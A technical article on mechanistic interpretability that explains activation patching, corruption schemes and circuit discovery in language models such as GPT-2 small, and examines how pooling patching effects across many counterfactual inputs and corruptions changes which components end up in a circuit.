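# Aggregating interpretability results across many counterfactual inputs and corruptions

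## Patching, counterfactual inputs and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts of a trained neural network compute its outputs. One of its main tools is activation patching. A researcher runs a language model on one prompt, replaces the activation (the numerical output) of one internal part with its value on a different prompt, and measures how much the model's answer changes. A large change means that the part carries information that differs between the two prompts and that the answer depends on.

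Each patching experiment uses one pair of prompts, but researchers usually want to make a claim about a whole behaviour, such as picking the right name to end a sentence. So they repeat the experiment over hundreds or thousands of pairs, sometimes with several rules for making the second prompt, and combine the results. How they combine them affects which parts of the network end up in the explanation.

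### The model as a graph

These networks are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would fit next. Its layers contain attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which transform the information at each position separately. Each component reads from a running sum, called the residual stream, and adds its output back to it.

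*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) treats the model as a directed graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge from node u to node v represents the part of v's input that comes from u. A node's input is the sum of all earlier outputs, so every node has an edge to every node downstream of it. GPT-2 small, released in 2019 and still the standard test model, has only 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, but its graph has 32,491 edges.

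### One patching experiment

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a simple example. The clean input, the prompt on which the model shows the behaviour under study, is "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome". The counterfactual input is "The Louvre is in". (Many papers call it the corrupted input.) The experiment takes three runs:

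1. Run the model on the clean input and record its output.
2. Run it on the counterfactual input and save the activations.
3. Run it on the clean input again, but replace the activation of one chosen component with the value saved in run 2, and let everything downstream recompute.

If the third run shifts the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information about which landmark the sentence is about. The experiment will probably miss a component that represents the fact that the sentence is in English, or that it concerns a place, because that component's activation is much the same in both runs. Patching detects only the difference between the two inputs, called the contrast. A corruption scheme is a rule for producing the replacement activations, such as swapping a name or adding random noise to the token embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens). Results can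 depend heavily on the scheme. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that two schemes identified mostly different heads on one of the tasks below.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the patching effect of a component e for a clean input x and a counterfactual input x′. In slightly simplified notation it is

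$$S(e, x, x') = Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x)).$$

Here $M_e(x)$ is the value that component e takes on input x, and $Y(x, m)$ is the output measure when the model runs on x with e set to m. The second term is the measure in the clean run. If the measure is 3.5 in the clean run and 2.3 in the patched run, S is −1.2, and a negative S means the patch hurt the behaviour. Sign conventions vary. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) subtracts in the other order, so that helpful components get positive scores, and Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, take the absolute value.

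For Y, most researchers use the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. A head that raises both logits equally leaves the difference unchanged, so the measure filters out components that merely favour, say, names over other words. The logit difference is also close to a linear function of the residual stream, so the contributions of separate components roughly sum. Probabilities lack this property, since adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when measures disagree, but they warn that a patch can also raise it by simply damaging a model that was favouring the wrong answer, which can be mistaken for a repair.

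The definition of S above describes noising, which patches a counterfactual activation into a clean run. Denoising patches a clean activation into a counterfactual run and checks whether the original behaviour returns. Noising tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it, and the two can disagree. Suppose that component C works only if A and B both supply the right signal. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, so noising identifies both. Denoising A alone does not restore the behaviour, because B still has its counterfactual value. If C needs only one of the two signals, noising A alone has no effect because B still works, but denoising either one restores the behaviour.

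Real models contain structures of the second type. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) found three heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name to the output. Disabling all three at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads copied the name instead.

### Three test tasks

Much of the evidence on pooling comes from three small tasks. In all three, a program inserts names, nouns or numbers into templates with fixed wording, so it is easy to generate thousands of matched pairs.

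For **indirect object identification (IOI)**, Wang and colleagues introduced prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The output measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gives the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The names come in two orders. If A is the recipient and B is the giver, the completed example has the order ABBA, and starting with "When John and Mary" gives BABA. The right answer is the same in both, but the repeated name first appears in a different place. A common counterfactual input changes the second "John" to a third name, so that neither "Mary" nor "John" is clearly the better ending. Another uses three unrelated names throughout.

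In the subject-verb agreement task, the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb such as "are", although the nearest noun is singular. The counterfactual input is "The key on the cabinet", which takes "is". Hanna and colleagues measure the total probability of verbs that agree with the subject minus the total probability of verbs that don't, while Méloux and colleagues use the logit difference.

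In the greater-than task, any two digits above 32 correctly complete the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", so comparing one right answer with one wrong answer would fit poorly. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), which introduced the task, instead sums the probabilities of all valid end years and subtracts those of the invalid ones. GPT-2 small averages 81.7% on this measure. In the counterfactual input, the starting year ends in "01", so nearly every end year is valid and the model no longer has to give low ones less probability.

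### From scores to a circuit

A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections (edges) that researchers claim carries out a behaviour. The simplest way to find one is to score every edge, rank the edges by absolute score, and keep the top n or all those above a threshold. The absolute value matters because some components push against the right answer, and ranking by helpfulness alone would drop them. ACDC, a widely used automated method, instead goes through the graph and removes any edge whose absence changes the model's output by less than a set amount.

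The usual check on the result is faithfulness. The researcher runs the model on clean inputs, replaces everything outside the circuit, and sees how much of the behaviour survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, express it as a ratio:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where m is the output measure, C the circuit, N the full network and ∅ the network with every component replaced. With invented values of 3.5 for the full network, 0.5 for the empty circuit and 2.9 for the circuit, f is 2.4/3.0, or 0.8. The ratio can exceed 1, for example when a circuit leaves out heads that work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues used a simpler comparison for their IOI circuit of 26 heads: its mean logit difference fell 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the behaviour. The replacement values matter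 here as well, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports several checks side by side because a change of replacement can even reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

Exact scores are expensive. Patching each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges separately over 1,000 pairs would take more than 32 million patched runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates them all from two forward passes and one backward pass per pair. For an edge from u to v it multiplies the change in u's output by the gradient of the output measure at v's input:

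$$S(e, x, x') \approx (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v Y(x),$$

with $z_u$ and $z'_u$ as u's outputs on the clean and the counterfactual input. This amounts to extending a straight line from the clean run, and it fails where the true response curves. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak match between EAP scores and exact ones (R² = 0.27), even though EAP did well overall at recovering circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. The worst case is a gradient of zero at the clean input. EAP then gives the edge a score of zero, however much the output would change further along.

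EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients) reduces this problem. It blends the embeddings of the two inputs in several proportions, takes the gradient at each blend, and uses the average in place of EAP's single gradient. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, which introduced the method, five blends were enough, and the resulting circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's.

### What researchers pool

Pooling can enter this procedure at three points: in the activations that replace the originals, in the effects, or in the finished circuits.

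Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a dataset, then measures the effect of that single replacement. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, taking a separate average for each template so that a given position always had the same grammatical role. Averaging keeps information that is constant across the dataset, such as that a position holds a name, and removes information that varies, such as which name it is.

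Pooling effects means computing S for each pair first and averaging afterwards:

$$\hat{S}(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(e, x_i, x'_i).$$

Most circuit discovery replaces a model's activations with those from counterfactual inputs and averages the effects over many examples. Resampling ablation draws the replacement from a random input and averages over many draws. Causal scrubbing extends this resampling to all activations that a hypothesis treats as interchangeable.

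Mean ablation can give a very different result from patching in each counterfactual activation separately and averaging the effects. Take a toy network whose output measure is 3a², where a is the activation of some head. On the clean input, a is 1 and the measure is 3. Two counterfactual inputs give a = 1 and a = −1. Patching in either value leaves the measure at 3, so the average effect is zero. However, the mean of the two activations is 0, a value the head never takes on any of these inputs, and patching it in lowers the measure to 0, an effect of −3.

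The last option is to run the whole discovery procedure several times, on different samples or under different corruption schemes, and combine the edges of the resulting circuits. If three runs select {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {a, e, f}, the union has six edges, the intersection contains only a, and a majority vote keeps a and b. An edge's inclusion frequency is the share of runs that select it, here 1 for a and 2/3 for b. The edges whose frequency reaches a chosen threshold form a consensus circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least three runs and a majority vote, because many edges in its experiments appeared in only one or two of three runs on the same kind of input.

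### What pooling can add and what it can hide

Repeating a patching experiment on one fixed pair of inputs gives the same effect each time, but that effect holds only for that pair. Averaging over many pairs estimates the expected effect over a distribution of inputs and reduces the influence of any particular name or verb. This is a good reason to pool results if the model does roughly the same thing on every input in the pool.

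Averaging an edge's effect across input pairs can hide how much the effect varies. For example, across 100 pairs, one edge might have an effect of −0.2 on every pair, while another has an effect of −2 on ten pairs and none on the other ninety. Both average −0.2 and get the same rank, although the second edge may belong to a separate mechanism that only some contrasts bring out. If the threshold for the size of the average effect were slightly above 0.2, both edges would be excluded from the circuit.

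Averages over prompts can also make a finished circuit look more faithful than it is. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared IOI circuits with GPT-2 small prompt by prompt. Under mean ablation, the hand-built circuit has a faithfulness of 0.956 and chooses the same name as the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model gets right, but it makes the same mistake on only 15.2% of the prompts that the model gets wrong. Whatever produces the model's errors therefore lies largely outside the circuit. These errors barely affect the average because they are rare (225 in one test set of 26,000), so a circuit could disagree with the model on every one of them and lose less than a percentage point of overall agreement.

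For every method of pooling, we therefore need to ask whether the components it keeps belong to a mechanism the model uses across the pooled inputs. We also need to ask whether the components it drops were noise or part of a mechanism that appears only under particular contrasts.

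## Choosing which inputs and corruptions to pool

Before averaging anything, a researcher has to decide which pairs of inputs to include, and that decision settles what the average measures. Méloux and colleagues write the quantity that circuit discovery tries to estimate for a component e as an expected value:

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x, x') \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[S(e, x, x')].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the joint distribution of clean and counterfactual inputs. In practice, it consists of a source of clean prompts and a corruption scheme that turns each prompt into a counterfactual one. The sample average $\hat{S}(e)$ estimates $\mu_e$ only for that $\mathcal{D}$. The same component can have a different $\mu_e$ under a different corruption scheme, so a claim about a head's importance is incomplete unless it specifies $\mathcal{D}$.

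If a component handles only what the two inputs share, such as the fact that both are in English, then $M_e(x') = M_e(x)$ and S is exactly zero. If this happens for every pair in $\mathcal{D}$, $\mu_e$ is also zero, and adding more pairs from the same scheme will not change it. Only a scheme that changes what the component handles, for instance by translating the prompt, could give it a nonzero score.

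In *Causal Contextualism*, Jonathan Schaffer makes a similar point about causes in general. He argues that a causal claim has four terms: c rather than c\* causes e rather than e\*. In his example, a railway switch can be set to local, express or broken. Someone sets it to local, and the passengers arrive slowly but safely. Setting it to local rather than broken caused them to arrive. Setting it to local rather than express only caused them to arrive slowly rather than swiftly, since they would have arrived either way. In a patching experiment, c is the clean activation and c\* is the counterfactual one, while e and e\* are the right answer and the chosen wrong answer used in the logit difference. Some philosophers reject the four-term view. The main reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* is that we can simply ask whether the effect would still have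 occurred without the cause. That is little help with a neural network, because a researcher can only remove an activation by replacing it with another value, even if that value is zero.

### Noise and token replacement

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda tested how much the corruption scheme matters by comparing two common ways to corrupt a prompt's key tokens. One adds strong Gaussian noise to the tokens' embeddings. The other replaces the tokens with related ones, turning "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in". They used denoising with both.

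Zhang and Nanda first tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues had earlier used noise and placed recall in the early-middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of factual prompts with equal lengths and different answers, and restored several adjacent MLP layers at a time. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, while token replacement gave one that was hardly noticeable. The noise peak was two to five times as high across the numbers of layers they tried. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, however, token replacement gave peaks up to four times as concentrated as those from noise.

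On indirect object identification, they corrupted the second "John" and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. How much the two schemes disagreed depended on the output measure. With the logit difference, both schemes detected the same seven heads, and noise detected one more. With the probability of the right name, both schemes detected only four of the nine heads that either detected. On the greater-than task, the schemes disagreed even with the logit difference, and both detected three of the ten heads that either detected.

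Which token was corrupted mattered more on IOI than whether it was corrupted with noise or replacement, at least with logit difference as the metric. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", they detected only one of the three name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output. When they instead replaced the other two names with random ones, they detected all three name movers and two heads that push against the right name, but missed the heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. The two experiments had three of nine heads in common.

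This makes sense given what each change does. Replacing the second "John" keeps both candidate names in the prompt and changes which one is the recipient. Replacing the other two names changes what the model has to copy. Neither list is wrong, but a researcher who ran only one experiment would have no sign of the heads the other found.

Noise and token replacement may give different results because noise puts the model into a state that never occurs on ordinary text. On clean prompts, the name movers place an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Token replacement preserves this pattern with the two names exchanged, whereas noise splits the attention almost evenly, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers recovered the full logit difference under token replacement but only about half of it under noise. Zhang and Nanda took these results as tentative evidence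 for this explanation. They recommend token replacement where suitable tokens exist, and trying different tokens where a prompt has several important ones.

The researcher must also choose the strength of the noise. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly weaker noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still recover the right answer, which leaves little to trace. Méloux and colleagues varied the amplitude in GPT-2 small over nine values from 0.01 to 5 and measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, the size of the intersection divided by the size of the union. The overlap varied most, relative to its mean, near an amplitude of 0.2, so some pairs of circuits there must have agreed much better than others. This may be because noise of this strength disrupts the model on some inputs and barely affects it on others, though the sweep does not test this. A single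 run at 0.2 would not reveal the variation in overlap.

Changing the scheme can also be fairly harmless. In the newer Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues found a greater-than circuit of 16 edges using counterfactual activations and one of 28 edges using dataset means. The reported overlap of 0.571 equals 16/28, so the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. For subject-verb agreement, the two circuits had 25 and 24 edges and differed by one edge.

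### One scheme or several

Pooling more pairs from one scheme gives a better estimate of one quantity (Méloux and colleagues also resampled their data to see how stable the resulting circuits are). Pooling across schemes estimates something else:

$$\mu_e = \sum_k w_k\, \mu_{e,k}, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1,$$

where $\mu_{e,k}$ is the expected effect under scheme k and $w_k$ is the share of pairs that come from it. The result is a weighted mixture of answers to different questions. More data will estimate the mixture more precisely, but it will not reveal what went into it.

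An effect averaged over several alternatives can differ from the effect relative to each of them. Weber and De Bal (2015), in *Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics*, describe guinea pigs that are black if they have the genes BB or Bb and white if they have bb. Having BB rather than bb makes an animal black, but having BB rather than Bb makes no difference. If we weighted bb and Bb equally, BB would have an average effect of one half, which matches neither comparison. Northcott (2008), in *Causation and contrast classes*, argues that a causal claim about a whole set of alternatives is well defined only if all of them make the difference or none do. By that standard, researchers have to check each corruption scheme separately before they can use a pooled score to support a causal claim about all of them.

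The following invented example has five components and three schemes for the IOI task. Each number is the fall in the logit difference when a researcher patches that component, so a component that helps the model has a positive effect (the opposite sign to S).

| Component | Scheme 1: change name order | Scheme 2: change name identity | Scheme 3: change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
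| B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| D | +0.6 on half the inputs, −0.6 on the rest | same | same |
| E | 0.9 on 5% of inputs, 0 elsewhere | same | same |

Suppose a dataset contains 900 pairs from scheme 1 and 100 from scheme 2. The pooled effect of A is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and that of B is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. With a threshold of 0.5, A enters the circuit and B does not. If the proportions were reversed, B would enter instead of A. This difference comes from the mix of pairs, not from a change in the model or sampling error. C enters the circuit whatever the weights. Keeping the schemes separate would also show which components pass the threshold under at least one scheme and which pass under all of them.

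Scheme 3 changes both order and identity in one experiment, but we can't work out its effects from the other two columns. If A responded only to the order of the names, its activation would change in the same way under schemes 1 and 3, and it would score 0.8 under both. Its score of 0.4 under scheme 3 means that A responds less to a new order when the names change as well. With a threshold of 0.5, a researcher who used only scheme 3 would discard both A and B. D and E behave identically under all three schemes, so no choice of weights can reveal the unusual way their effects vary from input to input.

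### Choosing schemes and weights

The best way to choose corruption schemes is to start from the claim the researcher wants to make. For each property the claim mentions, at least one scheme should change that property, and ideally only that property. The table below adapts suggestions from Heimersheim and Nanda, using the clean prompt "Mary and John … John", where the right answer is "Mary".

| Counterfactual input | What patching can trace |
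|---|---|
| "Alice and Bob … Bob" | where the model represents the names themselves |
| "Mary and John … Mary" | the recipient's name and its position |
| "John and Mary … Mary" | the recipient's name, with its position fixed |
| "Mary and John … Alice" | whether any name is repeated |
| "Alice and Bob … Charlie" | all of the above, without separating them |

Some researchers recommend small changes to the prompt for exploration, because these narrow down what a component tracks, and a wide set of prompts that varies everything the circuit should handle for checking its faithfulness. This suggests keeping corruption schemes separate while looking for components and pooling them when testing the finished circuit.

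It also matters whether the counterfactual input has a different right answer. *CircuitKIT* reserves paraphrases and added distractors for testing a finished circuit, because a pair with the same answer gives attribution patching no useful signal. That is a sensible default, but patching a single component can have a large effect even when both unpatched runs give the same answer. For example, Scheme 1 turns "When Mary and John" into "When John and Mary", and the right answer stays "Mary". Suppose that A signals whether later heads should copy the first name or the second. On the reversed prompt, it would signal the second. Patched into the clean run, that signal points to "John", and the logit difference falls.

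Weights should follow from the claim too. If the claim concerns some body of text, each scheme's weight should reflect how often that kind of difference matters there. Usually no such body of text exists, and researchers either weight every scheme equally or let the number of available pairs set the weights. The result of equal weighting depends on how someone divided up the schemes. In the invented example, A and B both average 0.4 over the three schemes. If the researcher added a fourth scheme that was nearly a copy of scheme 1, A would rise to 0.5 and B would fall to 0.3. Fixing the weights before seeing any scores at least prevents a researcher from choosing weights that give the tidiest circuit.

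Schemes can also carry unequal weight because they disturb the model by different amounts. Suppose one scheme lowers the logit difference by 4 and another by 1. A component responsible for half of each drop scores 2 under one scheme and 0.5 under the other, so the stronger scheme dominates the average. Zhang and Nanda divide each effect by the full gap between the clean and corrupted runs, which would make both scores 0.5. This fails for changes like scheme 1, where the answer stays the same and the gap is close to zero. Dividing by it would inflate every score, including those of components that hardly matter. For such schemes it is safer to report the raw effects separately.

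### Matched and unmatched pairs

An input and its counterfactual form a matched pair if they differ in one chosen respect, and an unmatched pair if they may differ in many. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses both kinds. For IOI, it swaps the roles of the two names and keeps the sentence template. For multiple-choice questions, it reorders the answer options, which changes the correct label but not the question. For arithmetic, it pairs each problem with a randomly chosen problem of the same format, so the numbers and the answer can all change.

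Matched pairs make a score easier to interpret. If only the first number in a sum changes, a component with a large effect must respond to that number or to something computed from it, such as the total. If both numbers change, the component might respond to either. But matched pairs take more work to build, because the prompts should usually have the same number of tokens, so that a given position plays the same role in both, and someone has to decide in advance which differences are interesting. Matched pairs also miss components that respond to a difference nobody thought of. Random partners are more likely to reveal these components because they vary more things. If the partners come from the same task, the replacement activations are also ones that the model produces on real inputs, which Makou and colleagues cite as an advantage.

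Random pairing, however, is itself a mixture of schemes, with weights that depend on the dataset. Suppose the IOI prompts in the invented example come in two name orders and use one of two sets of names, with all four combinations equally common. A random partner is then equally likely to match the clean prompt in both respects, differ only in order, differ only in names, or differ in both. The expected effect of A is (0 + 0.8 + 0 + 0.4)/4 = 0.3. For C, the expected effect is only 0.675, although every actual change has an effect of 0.9, because a quarter of the pairs contain no relevant difference. Matched pairs could use exactly the same prompts on both sides and give different scores, because matching would change only the joint distribution of clean and corrupted prompts.

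Once a researcher has chosen a way to pair inputs, keeping the pairs fixed may help. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition in locating circuits, explains that the MIB benchmark assigns every input a set counterfactual partner so that evaluations are consistent. This makes the comparison between methods fair, because all of them are tested on the same pairs. But a component could rank highly because of the particular partners in the benchmark, and that error would affect every method. For a claim about the model itself, it is worth drawing new partners from the same scheme a few times to see whether the ranking holds.

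## Averaging patching effects

After fixing the pairs, the researcher patches each component in every pair, averages its effects, ranks the components by the size of their averages and keeps the highest-ranked ones. Suppose that patching a head lowers the logit difference by 1.2 on one pair and by 0.6 on another, and raises it by 0.3 on a third. The average fall is (1.2 + 0.6 − 0.3)/3 = 0.5. Dropping the signs before averaging gives 0.7 instead, so with a threshold of 0.6, the head enters the circuit only under the second method.

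*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes the usual procedure as averaging each edge's scores first, then keeping the edges with the largest absolute averages. *MINAR* (2026), which looks for circuits in graph neural networks, does the same. The selected edges also have to form a connected graph. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad et al., 2025) describes a common greedy algorithm that starts at the output and works backwards, adding the highest-ranked edges into components it has already selected. An edge with a high average can therefore be left out of the circuit if the component it feeds into is never selected.

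### Averaging activations or averaging effects

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, stress in an appendix that mean ablation and resampling ablation are quite different. Write f(a) for the output measure on a given prompt when the component has activation a. Mean ablation gives f(E[a]) and resampling gives E[f(a)]. The two are equal if f is linear, but attention and MLP blocks make it nonlinear. For a smooth f and activations that don't vary too much, the gap is roughly

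$$\mathbb{E}[f(a)] - f(\mathbb{E}[a]) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, f''(\mathbb{E}[a])\, \mathrm{Var}(a).$$

In the earlier toy network (3a², with a at 1 or −1), the second derivative is 6 and the variance of a is 1. Half their product is 3, which is the damage that appeared only under mean ablation.

Mean ablation can also miss damage that resampling detects. Suppose a head's activation a is 4 on half the inputs and 0 on the other half, and the output measure is the smaller of a and 2, so it levels off once a reaches 2. On a clean input with a = 4, the measure is 2. Resampling draws another 4 half the time, which changes nothing, and a 0 half the time, which lowers the measure by 2, so the average fall is 1. Mean ablation sets a to 2, which leaves the measure at 2, so the head's estimated effect on this input is zero.

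Plain EAP can't detect this difference at all. For one clean input the gradient is the same whichever counterfactual activation the researcher uses, so averaging the scores over n counterfactual inputs gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (z'_i - z)^\top \nabla Y = (\bar{z}' - z)^\top \nabla Y,$$

which is exactly the EAP score for the mean activation. In the example both scores are zero, because the response is flat at a = 4. Researchers who want to know whether the choice between the two ablations matters for a component have to run the actual patches.

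McGrath and colleagues think resampling is probably the more principled choice, since every replacement is an activation the model actually produces. However, its results are noisy. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with its values on 15 other prompts. On average, this reduced the layer's direct contribution to the top-scoring token to about zero, but the individual replacements varied a lot. They also found that later layers partly compensated for the loss, and in the middle of the network this offset about 70% of the reduction in the token's logit. Averaging over more replacements gives a more precise estimate, but only of the effect that remains after this compensation.

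### Choosing the least harmful constant

A replacement can do harm in two ways, according to Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. It deletes information about the current prompt, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. If a researcher patches an activation from a prompt about Alice and Bob into one about Mary and John, later layers lose "Mary" but may also receive "Alice". Li and Janson want to measure only the deletion, so they replace the component with whichever constant does the least damage on average:

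$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\,[L(P_a(x), P(x))].$$

Here P(x) is the model's normal prediction, $P_a(x)$ is its prediction with the component set to a, and L is a loss that grows as the two diverge. This method is called optimal ablation.

In the example with activations 0 and 4, the full model's output is 0 on half the inputs and 2 on the other half. If L is the squared difference, setting a to 0, 2 or 4 gives an average loss of 2. Setting a to 1 gives an output of 1 on every input and an average loss of 1. Resampling draws either 0 or 4, so its expected loss is also 2. In general, a replacement drawn independently of the prompt is a random choice among constants, so its expected loss can't be lower than that of the best constant. Li and Janson use this argument to prove that optimal ablation gives the smallest loss of any method whose replacement carries no information about the prompt.

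On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, they ablated each attention head and MLP block separately and compared the loss under different ablation methods. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 33% of the loss under mean ablation and 17.7% of the loss under resampling. They attribute the difference to spoofing. Optimal ablation also gave the component ranking closest to the one from patching with a matched counterfactual prompt, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.828 for resampling.

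Circuit discovery gives a less favourable result. In the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues measured the distance between the faithfulness of EAP circuits and that of the full model, averaged over circuit sizes. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the distance was 0.03 when EAP used counterfactual activations, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. They expected counterfactual activations to do best, because they also used them to test the circuits. The three replacements differed far less in the newer Qwen-2.5, at 0.15, 0.18 and 0.16. These scores support using the same replacement for discovery and testing, but they don't show that one replacement describes the model better.

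Optimal ablation also doesn't use the contrast between original and counterfactual prompts. It measures the loss when a component carries no information about the prompt, so it doesn't show whether the missing information concerned the order of the names or their identity. The loss counts changes in either direction, so helpful and harmful effects can't cancel. But it is still averaged over prompts, so ablating a component that matters on only 5% of them will produce a small loss.

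### Effects with opposite signs

If a component helps on some pairs and hurts on others, a signed average subtracts one from the other. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, measure how much of the total effect disappears this way with a cancellation ratio:

$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i S(e, x_i, x'_i)\right|}{\sum_i \left|S(e, x_i, x'_i)\right|}.$$

The ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. For the three pairs at the start, it is 1 − 1.5/2.1, or about 0.29. Kramár and colleagues found that cancellation was common across 120 IOI pairs in Pythia, a family of open language models.

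AtP\*, a refined version of attribution patching, defines a component's true contribution as the absolute value of its mean effect but estimates it with the mean of the absolute effects. This guards against errors in the gradient estimates, which could combine with cancellation to make an important component look negligible. The mean of the absolute values is never smaller than the absolute value of the mean, so the estimate is more likely to include a component that doesn't belong than to miss one that does. Exact patching then checks the top candidates using the original definition, so a component that helps on half the pairs and hurts equally on the rest would pass the first stage and fail the second.

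AtP\* also addresses cancellation within a single pair. Suppose a component raises the output measure by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the effect through later layers by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. To catch such cases, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This helped less when they averaged over many pairs, because such cancellation usually depends on the pair. Pooling makes the result more reliable here, since a component missed on one pair can still show up on others.

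Many automated methods also sum an edge's scores over all token positions in a prompt before averaging over prompts. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, tested how this affects EAP scores for IOI in GPT-2 small. They ranked the edges twice, taking absolute values at each position in one ranking and only after summing over positions in the other. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when they used the same method on different subsets of the data. But summing absolute values from each position can rank an edge with small effects at many positions above one with a large effect at a single position. When they replaced the sum of absolute scores with the largest one, 17.5% of the top edges changed. They instead propose scoring each edge separately at each position. For prompts of different lengths,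 they group tokens by role, so that "war" and "Black Plague" can both count as the subject.

Makou and colleagues found that adding signed EAP-IG scores over positions cancelled 7–13% of the total absolute score in five models. This overall loss is fairly modest, but it doesn't contradict Haklay and colleagues, who looked at the edges near the top of the ranking.

The output measure can also cause cancellation. Suppose a researcher always subtracts the "John" logit from the "Mary" logit, whichever name is correct. Patching from a "Mary" prompt into a "John" prompt will then tend to have the opposite effect from patching the other way, so the effects will average close to zero over a balanced set of pairs. Subtracting the incorrect answer's logit from the correct answer's prevents this.

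Whether to keep components with negative effects depends on what the circuit is for. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) keeps them to make the explanation complete. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues ranks edges by signed score for a metric that rewards finding helpful components, and by absolute score for a metric that rewards matching the full model's behaviour.

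Nikankin and colleagues tried removing edges whose scores had inconsistent signs. They averaged EAP-IG scores within each of 10 samples of the data and found that 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small on IOI had a positive average in some samples and a negative one in others. For Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions, the figure was 6.5%. On the validation data, keeping only edges with a reliably positive or negative score improved the first metric in all six combinations of model and task, but worsened the second, the distance from the full model, in four of them. For Qwen-2.5 on IOI, that distance rose from 0.025 to 0.285. The filter can also remove edges because their scores are small, so inconsistent signs may not account for all of the damage. Still, the result is a reason not to treat every edge with inconsistent signs as noise.

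### Choosing a summary

The invented example from the previous section, in which A and B each respond mainly to one kind of change, D's effects cancel and E acts on only 5% of inputs, shows what each summary keeps. Suppose that the three schemes supply equal numbers of pairs, and that A, B and C have the same effect on every pair within a scheme. With a threshold of 0.5, the results are:

| Summary | A | B | C | D | E | Selected |
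|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.045 | C |
| Mean of absolute values | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.045 | C, D |
| Median | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | C |
| 90th percentile of absolute values | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | A, B, C, D |
| 98th percentile of absolute values | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | all |
| Largest signed mean for any one scheme | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.045 | A, B, C |

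The signed mean keeps only C. This is correct if the goal is to find components with an average effect of at least 0.5, but A, B, D and E all have effects above that threshold on some pairs.

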